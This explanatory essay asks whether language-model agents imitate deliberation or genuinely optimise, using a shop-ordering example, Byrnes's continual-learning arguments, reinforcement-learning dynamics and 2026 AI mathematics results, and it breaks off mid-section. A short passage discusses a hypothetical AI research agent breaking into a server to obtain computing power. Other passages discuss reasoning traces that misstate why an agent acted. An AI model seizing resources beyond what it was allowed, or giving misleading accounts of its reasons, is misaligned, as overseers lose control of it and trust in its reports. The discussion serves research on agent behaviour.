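# Imitated deliberation and genuine optimisation in autonomous language-model agents

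## Imitation, optimisation and open-ended work: the basic ideas

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps. In each step it receives information about its surroundings, chooses an action, such as running a program or placing an order with a supplier, and receives the result. Before acting, it usually writes a passage that states a goal, compares some options and gives reasons. Researchers call this passage a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and it reads much like a person making up their mind. They disagree about whether the agent is selecting actions for their consequences or reproducing the way people write when they make decisions, which it learned from a very large number of human examples. A transcript of a good decision is often compatible with both explanations.

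### How a language-model agent works

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's software agent. A program first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model then generates text piece by piece. That text contains either a final message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command, adds the model's reasoning, the command and its output to the end of the prompt, and queries the model again. Keeping the reasoning in the prompt lets later steps build on it. One request can lead to hundreds of these rounds. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, the program replaces a long history with a shorter substitute when space runs low.

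The surrounding program is the scaffold (Bolin's word is "harness"). It supplies tools, memory, checks and procedures, and it matters a great deal because the model keeps nothing between calls. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, trace every reply to the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training), the text in front of it, and a random draw among the options those two leave open. A memory file from last week is part of that text. Because of the random draw, two identical copies of an agent can act differently on the same input, so a single run is weak evidence of how an agent chooses.

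The scaffold can also make some of the decisions. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes agents that manage stock. In each period the scaffold calls the model once, and the model returns an order quantity, a step-by-step rationale and optional notes for the next period. In one version the scaffold first calculates an order with a standard formula and shows it to the model, along with the formula's assumptions, so that the model can overrule it. In another the model only estimates the inputs, and the formula sets the order. Both versions produce sensible-looking orders with reasons attached, but in the second a few lines of ordinary arithmetic do the optimising.

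In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word across a large part of all the text people have published. This is imitation learning, which means training a model to reproduce the behaviour found in examples, in this case writing. The examples include business plans, minutes of meetings and textbook exercises with worked solutions, so a model can learn how a calculation goes as well as how shopkeepers talk. Some of the later training is also imitation, on examples of the conduct developers want. The rest is reinforcement learning, which rewards the results of the model's own attempts and makes the higher-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can depend on how a whole episode of many actions turned out, in which case training strengthens whatever led to success, whether or not any person wrote it that way. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, explicit or not,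 that maps what the agent has seen to what it does.

Imitation is a serious rival explanation because text contains so many descriptions of how people behave. Schulz and Scheuber discuss an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. It scored in the calm range at first, in the highly anxious range after reading a story about a traumatic event, and in between after reading a relaxation text. A model that extrapolates from published accounts of how people answer such questionnaires would give the same scores without having anything that resembles anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation. The same doubt applies to deliberation, since people have written about their decisions at least as often as about their fears.

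"Imitation" describes how a model learned, whereas "optimisation" describes what its policy does. A model that learns to predict the last line of a worked exercise, for example, may have learned to do the exercise. Whether a model is optimising therefore has to be tested from its behaviour, because its training history can't establish this.

### A test for optimisation

Optimisation means selecting actions because of their expected consequences for some objective. A good result can also come about without any such selection. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit, by contrast, would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. Kenton and colleagues reserve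 the word "agent" for systems that would adapt in this way. Current usage is looser and covers any model running in a loop, whether or not it would adapt.

The expected value of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. In the classic theory of rational choice, which *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) restates for language models, an agent picks the action with the highest expected value. This is the action *a* that maximises the sum of P(θ) × u(*a*, θ) over all states of the world θ, where P(θ) is the probability the agent assigns to state θ and u(*a*, θ) is the value of taking action *a* in that state.

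Suppose an agent orders cans of drink for a small shop. A can costs $1 and sells for $3, unsold cans are worthless, and demand will be either 20 or 60.

| Order | Profit if demand is 20 | Profit if demand is 60 | Expected profit, equal chances | Expected profit, 20% chance of high demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cans | $40 | $40 | $40 | $40 |
| 40 cans | $20 | $80 | $50 | $32 |
| 60 cans | $0 | $120 | $60 | $24 |

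If high and low demand are equally likely, the best order is 60. If high demand has only a 20% chance, the best order falls to 20, and an agent that still orders 60 loses $16 of expected profit compared with the best available action. That loss is its regret. An agent that recites the whole calculation correctly, including the $24, but still orders 60 is imitating the calculation.

A fair test has to change the figures by enough to change the best order. Each can beyond the twentieth costs $1 and brings in $3 only if demand is high, so it pays for itself when the chance of high demand is above one third. Moving the odds from 50% to 40% should therefore leave the order at 60. An agent that cuts its order at any bad news fails the test, and so does one that never cuts it. The test should also change the payoffs by enough to alter the best choice. If the odds stay even and the cost of a can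 rises to $2, the three orders have expected profits of $20, $10 and $0, and 20 cans is again the best choice.

In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, all now old models. (The "newsvendor problem" is what operations research calls the can-ordering problem.) Each unit sold for 12 francs, demand could fall anywhere from 1 to 300 with equal probability, and a unit cost 3 francs in one condition and 9 in the other. The best order is 225 units at the low cost and 75 at the high one. GPT-4 ordered 182 units on average at the low cost and 175 at the high cost, a drop of about 7 when the best response was a drop of 150. Human participants in an earlier experiment had cut their orders by about 43, and LLaMA-8B's average order went up. The written rationales often mentioned balance, and some contained the correct quantity, which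 the model then adjusted. The failure depended on the task and prompt. In a version with higher demand and the formula for the best order in the prompt, GPT-4o came within about one unit of the optimum at both costs.

Psychologists have used a similar test on animals and people for decades, and its results can be misread. They train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food worthless, for instance by poisoning it, and see whether the rat stops pressing. They call the pressing goal-directed if it stops and a habit if it continues. In several studies on people, participants ate one of the snacks they had been working for until they were tired of it, and many kept working for it anyway. Some researchers concluded that a single day's practice had formed a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still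 wanted the food. They replaced the snacks with money, so that the devalued outcome meant a loss, and most of their 107 participants adjusted their behaviour. Apparent habits were more common among participants who had misunderstood the instructions about the change.

Experimenters should check that a language-model agent has registered the new odds before concluding that it ignores them. A sales forecast in the middle of a very long prompt may have no effect on the agent's order for reasons that have little to do with imitation. It also helps to vary odds and payoffs separately. According to *Translational studies of goal-directed action as a framework for classifying deficits*, goal-directed action combines knowledge of what an action causes with the value of the outcome, and either part can fail without the other.

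Kenton and colleagues hold that a policy learned through reinforcement learning will usually fail this test once training is over, because the policy is then frozen; the training process adapts, much as a thermostat's designers, rather than the thermostat, would adapt. A language model's weights are also frozen in use, but its prompt can include information about a change, so the model can pass without retraining. Whether it does has to be checked case by case.

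The other complication is randomness. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* argues that an agent can have beliefs and pursue goals coherently without maximising exactly. One of its examples is an agent that chooses each option with probability proportional to an exponential of its expected value, so it chooses better options more often. Suppose the shop's agent does this, and each extra $10 of expected profit makes an order about 2.7 times as likely. If the chance of high demand is 50%, it orders 60 cans 67% of the time and 20 cans 9% of the time. If the chance is 20%, it orders 60 cans 12% of the time and 20 cans 61% of the time. It makes many mistakes, but its choices respond to consequences. Optimisation in this sense comes in degrees, and it shows up only over repeated runs.

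### Faithful traces, optimising policies and successful agents

In the shop, an agent can have any one of three properties without the other two: its trace can be faithful, meaning that it reports the factors that actually produced the action; its policy can optimise; and it can succeed. Discussions of agents often conflate these properties.

An agent could write "we always order 60, so 60 again" and order 60 for exactly that reason, in a week when high demand has a 20% chance. The trace would be faithful, but the policy doesn't account for the odds. If only 20 customers turn up, the agent earns nothing that week.

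Another agent changes its order between 60 and 20 exactly as the odds require, but the reason given in its trace is always a tip from the supplier that had no influence on the order. At even odds it orders 60, but only 20 customers come, so its shop earns nothing either. The agent was unlucky, but its policy still optimises. Anyone relying on the trace would misunderstand how it works.

Success without either of the other two is perhaps the most difficult case for anyone judging an agent by its record. An agent can write out expected-value arithmetic that has no effect on its order, order 60 every week by following a pattern, and make $120 whenever 60 customers come. If the odds stay even for a year, its accounts will look the same as a true optimiser's.

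Poor results are just as hard to interpret. An agent may choose well on the basis of a bad estimate, or lack the skill to carry out a sound choice. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that consistent failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) try to separate goal-directedness from ability. They test a model on the parts of a task, estimate from this how well it could do on the whole task, and measure how much of that potential it uses. An agent that fully uses its abilities, however modest, scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 scored below 1, even on small tasks such as building the tallest possible two-block tower from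 a set of at most five blocks.

An agent can also act consistently with its own estimates even if they are inaccurate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) offered models contracts that paid off only if they completed a task, and asked them how likely they were to succeed. The models' decisions were approximately rational given the chances they had stated. This is evidence of optimisation, at least in a simple setting with explicit numbers. It doesn't show that the stated chances were accurate, and an agent that runs a shop on bad forecasts can lose money even if it reasons well from them.

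### From one order to a whole shop

Deciding how many cans to order this week is a narrow task. It has a short list of answers, it ends when the order is placed, and a single figure measures success. Running the whole shop is open-ended, meaning that there is no fixed list of options, no set end and no complete test of success, and the agent must set its own subgoals. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool, 2025) defines open-ended environments in nearly the same way, as ones with no fixed end state, time horizon or final objective. An agent running the shop must decide whether to sell cans at all, what to charge, which supplier to trust and whether to spend an hour on an angry customer. Its choices this week also change the problem it faces next week. Several companies have given agents real shops to run on roughly these terms.

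Open-ended work is harder for the agent and harder to assess. Nobody can draw up a table of expected profits for running a shop, so an observer can't compute the agent's regret. The observer can still change one circumstance and see whether the agent's behaviour shifts in a sensible direction, but will often be unsure what the best response would have been.

Nachkov and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B, a very small model by current standards, in the usual loop, adding a step in which the agent proposes its own task and a file in which it can keep notes. It followed long, detailed instructions reliably, but when the request was vague it tended to give up early or look around too little. When it chose its own tasks, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a palindrome checker and several programs to test for perfect numbers. It solved these tasks very well, but repeated some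 when it had failed to note that they were done. Nachkov and colleagues attribute its choice of tasks to statistical patterns in the training data, and the choice looks like imitation of typical programming exercises. Results from one tiny model are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, but they do show that an agent can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at choosing them.

### What people ask of a rational agent

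There is no agreed definition of rationality to hold agents to. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, find that AI researchers mostly look for the best expected outcome, economists for consistency and philosophers for justified belief, while psychologists are still arguing. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, divide the subject into theoretical rationality, which concerns beliefs, and practical rationality, which concerns action. Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Rationality in Language and Multimodal Agents*, have four requirements: decisions should rest on fact, avoid contradiction, ignore irrelevant context and rank the options by expected outcome. For an agent with a shop to run, the usual demands come to roughly this:

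- Its beliefs should be coherent. An agent that orders stock on a 50% chance of high demand and plans staffing for the same week on a 20% chance is wrong somewhere, whatever the true figure is.
- Its preferences should be stable. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists the standard axioms, among them completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and transitivity (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). Recent models do well on this when researchers simply ask them. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking fitted to each of seven models predicted about 94% of further choices between pairs of outcomes. Whether a model will then work harder for the things it ranks higher is another matter.
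- It should fit means to ends, which is what the can-ordering test examines.
- It should seek information when the information is worth its cost. With a perfect forecast the shop would order 60 before a busy week and 20 before a quiet one, and at even odds it would earn $80 on average instead of $60. A forecast is therefore worth up to $20, and an agent that pays $30 for one is being as careless as an agent that turns one down at $5. The models that Everitt and colleagues tested often fell short here: they could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole job, but took too few measurements when it was one step in building a tower.
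- It should revise its plans when the reasons for them have gone. If the street festival is off and the supplier has not yet shipped the 60 cans, the order should come down.

No person meets all of these all of the time, and in one tradition, bounded rationality, choices need only be good enough given limited time and knowledge.

There are three competing views of language-model agents. The first is that they only imitate deliberation, the second is that training on results makes them optimise, and the third is that they can work autonomously if their choices are good enough and they have support from outside the model. The evidence bears on five questions: whether the written reasoning determines the action, whether agents act on what they know, when imitation is enough, how agents fail when they have open-ended responsibility, and whether more capable agents are more consistent.

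## The view that language-model agents only imitate deliberation

People who hold this view think the agent in the can-ordering example writes that demand looks weak and cuts its order because a shopkeeper's notes would probably continue that way. The simplest argument for the view concerns what pretraining rewards. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a more careful argument about what imitation can't teach.

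### Goals as a pattern in text

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, a forum essay from the time of GPT-4, proposes that "the AI might not want anything at all, it might just do things". Its best example is from board games. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, was rewarded for winning. A language model in pretraining is rewarded for predicting the next move a player made, whether that player went on to win or lose, so it isn't trained to find the best move. The essay explains agents in the same way. In text, plans usually follow goals and action usually follows plans, so a model that has written down a goal goes on to write a plan and then act on it. If someone points out a mistake, the model corrects it because a correction usually comes next.

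The essay calls this rationality brittle, though not fake. A model that behaves rationally because it is emulating rational people may start emulating something else at any point. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot wrote angry messages to a user, which the essay treats as unremarkable because the model had learned from so many heated exchanges. Such an agent could be very good at pursuing a goal it had picked up more or less by accident.

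One commenter made a strong point in reply: text often gives a result without the working, so a model that has to predict the result must find some process that produces it, whether or not that process resembles anything a person wrote. The essay's author agreed that models would become more rational as they improved, but saw no guarantee that their irrational failures would fall to zero. In a footnote, the author also allows that later stages of training might change this conclusion. Developers now rely heavily on training by reward, so an argument from pretraining alone applies less to current models than it did to GPT-4.

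### What Byrnes thinks imitation can't copy

Byrnes set out his argument in two essays in early 2026 and in long exchanges with readers. He argues that random actions would almost never achieve something impressive, such as founding a company and running it for years, so something must be picking the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice. Either the system copies what a skilled person would do, or it searches for actions that lead to outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism and which amounts to optimisation. He thinks language models get their abilities almost entirely from copying.

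He still held this view in July 2026, when he wrote *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*. A forum editor who featured the post singled out two of its arguments. The first is that a model can learn something from every token (a word or piece of a word) through imitation, while reinforcement learning needs orders of magnitude more tokens to teach it anything new. The second is that imitation supplies the reasoning strategies that people already have, and reinforcement learning may mostly make the model better at choosing when to use each one.

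Byrnes argues that copying cannot reproduce continual learning, the lasting improvement that comes from experience after initial training. His central examples are AlphaZero, a program that plays a million games against itself, and a person who spends twenty years in a new career. In each case, learning permanently changes the weights, or their equivalent in a brain. New knowledge builds on old, and the learner works out things that nobody has demonstrated. Byrnes complains that people who discuss language models often reduce continual learning to a problem of losing track of information, which a longer prompt or a better notebook might solve. He says no system of notes would let a 15-year-old skip the twenty years it takes to become a 35-year-old expert.

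Byrnes imagines a network of the kind used in language models observing another program as it learns the Atari game Breakout by trial and error, from its first random moves through a million rounds of practice. The network learns to predict the program's moves, and its developers then freeze its weights. Byrnes doesn't expect the frozen network to go on improving for another ten million moves and discover strategies that it never saw the program use. The program improves by changing its weights repeatedly, each change building on the last, and the frozen network would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary calculations. An imaginary computer of unlimited power could do this, because it could test every possible program against the record until it found the learning algorithm itself. A real network can only learn the closest approximation that its fixed structure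 can express. Running the learning algorithm is no longer imitation, but it is the only practical way to find out what a large one does after millions of steps.

Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, would learn category theory and all the usual beginners' misunderstandings. He doubts that it would learn how to make sense of a subject well enough to invent a field that doesn't exist yet.

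This claim is much narrower than the one about board games. Byrnes thinks language models have captured deep and wide knowledge, and he says he isn't one of the people who call them "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together without understanding them. He also thinks a frozen model can do a task that would take a skilled programmer a day, without learning anything. A person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such a task by recombining things they already knew. So his argument doesn't rule out an agent that changes its order of cans exactly as the odds require. Byrnes predicts trouble when the material is unfamiliar and its parts all depend on one another, as in a company's peculiar private software.

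### The missing textbook and the sealed box

To illustrate the limit, Byrnes proposes training a model on text from which the developers have removed linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) and everything that derives from it. They would then put one or more linear algebra textbooks into the model's prompt and let it write out its reasoning at any length. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that the books don't directly cover, or develop the subject further, but nobody has run the experiment.

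Byrnes bases this on how a model writes. It produces one token at a time, and each token comes from a forward pass, a single run through the network's layers. The number of layers is fixed, which limits how many things the model can work out one after another within a pass. To understand eigenvectors (directions that a matrix stretches without turning), one first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. Most sentences in the textbook connect one of these unfamiliar terms to another. A student needs weeks or months with the book, but her brain changes during that time, and sentences that were gibberish begin to make sense. The model's weights stay the same, so at every token it looks at the book "with fresh eyes" and has one pass in which to understand enough of it to write something useful. According to Byrnes, the model's own notes don't solve this problem because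 they are only more text to be understood, just as a student who received her own notebook from the future would still need weeks to understand it.

In the other thought experiment, a datacenter is full of minds as capable as human geniuses, which live in a virtual world and have no contact with the outside. Byrnes expects that after the equivalent of a hundred years, they would have developed new sciences and new schools of philosophy. Humanity has already done something similar, since people invented writing, mathematics and industry without any outside teacher and with much the same brains they had in the Stone Age.

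If the box contains language models that store their discoveries in ever longer prompts, they run into the textbook problem. If the system updates their weights instead, it needs some way to decide which new ideas to keep. If it keeps whatever seems right to the models, some mistakes will get through, the next round of training will make the models more confident in them, and later rounds will build on them. Byrnes expects the models to get worse in this way. One reader answered that each new model might also be better at spotting its predecessors' mistakes, so a sufficiently reasonable model could keep correcting itself. Byrnes thinks the process must select ideas by their consequences. After enough rounds, almost everything in the models would come from that selection rather than from human text.

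He therefore also holds that, although today's models mostly imitate, any system that could make open-ended progress in the box would be an optimiser. He expects it to be a ruthless one unless somebody finds a way to prevent that. The argument that models need consequences to correct their ideas is more persuasive than the prediction about the textbook, because it doesn't depend on the details of one architecture. It also allows for a mixed system in which an imitator proposes ideas and something else tests them.

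### Can notes do the work of learning?

The commenter who wrote the longest reply agreed that current models are bad at continual learning and would fail the linear-algebra test, but thought further scaling of present methods could plausibly change that. An agent that writes itself a note about where to look the next time it encounters a certain bug has already changed its future behaviour without changing its weights. A model also keeps a cache of activations, the intermediate results that each layer computed for earlier tokens, which it uses when processing new ones. The commenter argued that there isn't much difference in principle between altering the weights and altering the cache in how they affect the next token. If a model came up with the concept of a matrix and explained it well in writing, the cached results for that explanation could serve as a newly learned concept.

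Byrnes objected that cached information can't move back to earlier layers. When the fourth layer processes a later word, it can't use what the seventh layer computed about an earlier one, so each new pass must restart from shallow results. The commenter accepted this but pointed out that writing gets around it, because a conclusion reached in the last layer can be output as a token and fed back into the first. A long reasoning trace therefore allows thousands of passes in sequence, and a well-chosen explanation might let the early layers quickly compute what the model had first reached slowly. Byrnes answered that the textbook presumably contains good explanations already. He didn't believe that any string of words could explain eigenvectors, in one pass, to a model that had never seen linear algebra.

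The commenter's last argument was that reinforcement learning that rewards success on long tasks can favour models that write explanations suited to their own early layers, try several of them, and notice when one isn't helping. This might be messy and extremely inefficient, but so was the human invention of linear algebra. The commenter also suspected that AI could automate AI research without learning anything that deep on the job.

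The exchange ended without agreement. Another participant found the point about limited depth convincing, but wondered whether it would still hold if a small change to the architecture let the first layer see the last layer's results for the previous token. If that change would be enough to answer the point, it is not obvious why written reasoning, which also passes a compressed version of those results back to the first layer, could never be. The commenter who had defended notes claimed only that models "might be able to get by" when they have to compress everything into words.

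Byrnes seems to require too much of a single pass. A model can write a useful next token without understanding eigenvectors, as long as the token makes the following passes a little easier. Byrnes's answer is that a language model could in principle carry out any computation step by step on paper, including ones it doesn't understand, but he considers this an unrealistic way to learn a subject. The disagreement is then about how much understanding a model can put into text that it will later read quickly, which only experiments can settle.

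Readers offered only small experiments. Some researchers have trained networks on the records of reinforcement-learning programs as they learn, and report that the networks can then learn new tasks with their weights frozen. Byrnes asked for a case in which the network found a better strategy than any in its records. A commenter offered a graph but later agreed that it didn't show this, because the network had probably been trained on records from a later stage than the graph covered, when the program it imitated performed better. Byrnes compared the result to watching a friend spend an hour discovering how to beat the final enemy in a video game and then doing it yourself in five minutes. You have learned to beat that enemy without learning how to discover such strategies. Another reader trained a small network to imitate a standard method for finding the best of several slot machines. The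 training runs lasted 50 choices, and the network, with its weights frozen, was still learning successfully at the hundredth, though this is about the simplest task there is.

Others accept that prompts alone won't be enough but doubt that a radical change is needed. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* describes several possible solutions, including written notes, compressed caches that a model can reuse, and distillation. Distillation moves knowledge from the prompt into the weights by training a model to make the same predictions without a document as it would with the document in its prompt. The essay leaves open whether a combination of these would be enough or a more fundamental change is needed, and it describes learning that builds on earlier learning as the area where language models are still weakest.

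One of Byrnes's critics had been a prominent advocate of the idea that learning within a prompt is inadequate. The critic reported that this idea had, on the whole, made their predictions worse, and now leaned towards betting that occasional retraining on a model's own reasoning would be enough. This is one person's record, but predictions are a fair test of a theory about what machines won't be able to do.

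### The mathematics of late 2026

In one of these threads, a reader argued to Byrnes that a new AI system had just succeeded at mathematics by a process that looked rather like human research. Byrnes replied that the system relied on Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step, to find out which of its proofs were valid, and that people had done mathematics for centuries without such help. He ended by saying that time would tell.

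Much stronger results followed within the year. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks and that the proof fills some 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Independent experts confirmed the proof the next day. Two weeks later, OpenAI published an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed spaces that can be deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* reports that the six papers total about 465 pages and that the Lean proof reaches the main result by a different route from the paper it accompanies.

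These results are evidence against the view that a model only reproduces the appearance of reasoning. Nobody had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for Claude to copy, and 17 million lines that merely resembled a proof would not have passed the checker. But the results don't by themselves show that the model did the optimising. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and a model has a one in ten chance of guessing each step correctly. Its chance of writing the whole proof in one attempt is 1 in 10^100. If a checker rejects every wrong step at once, the model needs only about 1,000 guesses. Even if the model were a pure imitator, the model and checker together would still select steps by whether they worked.

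The search behind the real results was large. Live Science's *AI's failed attempt to crack the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Claude tried more than 600 lines of attack on the problem in July without success, and that OpenAI used around 10,000 agents on an earlier famous problem, the Navier–Stokes equations. But Lean can only confirm that a step follows from what came before, not show a mathematician or a model which valid steps are worth taking.

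Alpöge's account suggests that Claude contributed some of that judgement. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes a letter in which Alpöge describes steering the work towards combining two ideas from a simpler setting. The proof descends from Stepanov's argument about a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis. That argument depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times the same root counts, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum of length X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X, or a thousand lifts for a sum of a million terms. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He writes that Claude far outpaced him towards the end.

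A suggestion like that is hard to explain as a typical continuation of anything. It is good evidence that the model can pick out promising steps, at least with an expert setting the direction. But a finished proof can't show whether Claude would have chosen differently if the problem had been different, which is the test for optimisation, or how it would choose where nothing can check the result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that models which solve the hardest mathematical problems will still struggle to plan a wedding. Running a shop is more like planning a wedding, because its results can't be checked the way a proof can.

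Byrnes's own claim holds up better, though the proof still counts somewhat against it. He never said that models couldn't solve hard problems with concepts they already had, and Claude had learned from nearly all published mathematics. It is still unclear whether the proof needed new concepts. According to Understanding AI, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would probably require either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. A new connection would fit Byrnes's picture of recombination quite well. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* gives several experts' first impressions. Jonathan Keating of Oxford found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, but thinks that Claude's proof has "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard thinks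 it is too early to say how much of Claude's proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much uses existing techniques. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but don't yet know what it is.

The Poincaré result looks similarly mixed. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that the model used established methods to build an infinite family of spaces and a calculation from the 1990s to distinguish them from the ordinary sphere. The proof builds partly on work by Ciprian Manolescu of Stanford, who says it also contains new ideas.

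The size of the Riemann proof is harder for Byrnes to explain. He expects models to fail when a prompt contains many layers of interconnected material unlike anything in pretraining. According to Hindustan Times, Claude's description of its proof in ordinary language ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and later results in a proof depend on earlier ones. If the model's weights stayed fixed over those six weeks, it must have built many layers of results on earlier ones that it knew only from its own notes and files. Byrnes could answer that each result used familiar concepts, so the model was keeping track of information rather than learning a new way to think. That answer is consistent with what he wrote before the proof, but it allows recombination to achieve far more than most people expected. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date.

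Another sceptic in these discussions has said it would be a real surprise if mathematicians read concepts directly out of a model's reasoning, found them interesting and used them in further theory. The nearest case so far is Claude's failed attempt in the summer, which led to progress on a related problem. Live Science reports that Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine confirmed that result by a more intuitive method and then went beyond it. Anthropic presented the result as evidence that models can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas, a more modest claim than saying they supply new ones. It may take months or years to find out whether the Riemann proof contains concepts of this kind, since even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of its arguments. The linear-algebra experiment would test Byrnes's view more directly, because the experimenters would know which concepts the weights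 already contained.

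## The view that training on results makes agents optimise

People who hold this view can accept that pretraining teaches a model to imitate. They think this imitation matters less and less, because developers now also train agents on whether their attempts succeed, and an agent can sound like a good shopkeeper without selling anything.

### What rewarding results does to a policy

If 60% of the shopkeepers in the training text order 60 cans every week, a model that predicts them well will order 60 cans about 60% of the time, even if most of those shopkeepers went bankrupt. Reinforcement learning instead favours the attempts that worked. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes this as selection, in which a loop can run many copies of a model, carry those whose actions earned a reward into the next round, and drop the rest. Adjusting a single model has a similar effect on both its reasoning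 traces and its actions.

Suppose pretraining has left the shop's agent with three habits. In most weeks it orders 60 cans regardless of the odds of high demand, in some it orders 20 regardless, and occasionally it uses the odds to work out the better order. During training, the chance of high demand is 50% in half the weeks and 20% in the other half. The prices are the same as before.

| Habit | Share at the start | Average weekly profit | Change in score |
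|---|---|---|---|
| Always order 60 | 60% | $42 | −0.12 |
| Always order 20 | 30% | $40 | −0.66 |
| Follow the odds | 10% | $50 | +0.78 |

The last column uses a rule from *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). Each habit has a score that determines its share of the mixture. Training changes that score in proportion to w × (r − R), where w is the habit's current share, r is its reward and R is the mixture's average reward, here $42.20. After enough rounds the agent will follow the odds nearly every week, although only one example in ten did so.

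Under the same rule, training on results can fail to produce an optimiser. A habit that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, which fits Byrnes's suggestion that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already has. And if the odds had been even in every training week, following the odds and always ordering 60 would both have earned $60. The score for always ordering 60 would then have risen six times as fast, because that habit started with six times the share. Rewarding results therefore produces an optimiser only if the training varies enough for fixed habits to lose money.

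Reward can also spread traits that contributed nothing to success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a simple policy on 512 prompts with 16 possible actions each. It rewarded a hidden quality of the actions, and a trait that tended to accompany that quality became more common even though it never entered the reward. Written deliberation could spread in the same way. If attempts with long comparisons of options also tend to contain good orders, training will produce more long comparisons, whether or not they influence the orders.

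### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made his argument when models were still poor at long projects and showed few signs of wanting anything. He claimed that these were more or less the same fact. He uses "wanting" only to describe a pattern of behaviour. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples, for example, if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

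A long task in the real world runs into unforeseen problems. An agent that drifts towards a new target at each problem will rarely reach its original one, so an agent that reliably succeeds must keep returning to its target. Soares calls this "wanting" and considers the point almost a tautology.

The argument is nearly true by definition, which makes it hard to deny but limits its use. A year of profits doesn't show that an agent wants profit if nothing went wrong that year. The argument applies to agents that keep succeeding as circumstances change, and experiments have to establish whether a given agent does. Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis looks like an example, since Claude kept at the problem after hundreds of failed attempts, although Alpöge helped keep it on course.

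It is harder to say how far the wanting extends. One of Soares's readers pointed out that a chess program steers towards checkmate without accounting for anything outside the game. If someone plans to switch it off after a certain move, it can still play that move. The reader suspected that a language model's aims may be similarly confined to the story it is currently writing.

*Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between two researchers, considers a harder case, in which an AI that can carry out a six-month research project runs short of computing power and could get more by breaking into a server. One researcher thinks an AI this capable would probably consider breaking in, because research constantly requires noticing that something is missing, getting it and revising the plan. An AI that had practised this in thousands of settings would be unlikely to make an exception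 for servers. The other thinks the AI might have learned many human tactics and how to combine them. It could then know how to break into a server without ever using that knowledge when it plans, just as it might search ahead in chess but repeat jokes it has heard without considering their effect.

The first researcher replied that any really novel project has more than ten steps further from the training data than stealing computing power is. The other could not refute this, but neither could say how to measure that distance. They had agreed from the start that the project requires setting objectives, testing ideas and revising plans. So if an agent reliably runs a shop through strikes, price wars and broken fridges, Soares's argument gives good reason to think it optimises over most of what happens in the shop. Whether it would also optimise over things outside the shop is a separate question.

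### The money pump

The coherence argument starts from the money an agent can lose by having inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers lemonade to iced tea, cola to lemonade, and iced tea to cola, and will pay $1 to swap a crate of any drink for a crate of one it prefers. It begins with a crate of iced tea, and a wholesaler offers it three trades.

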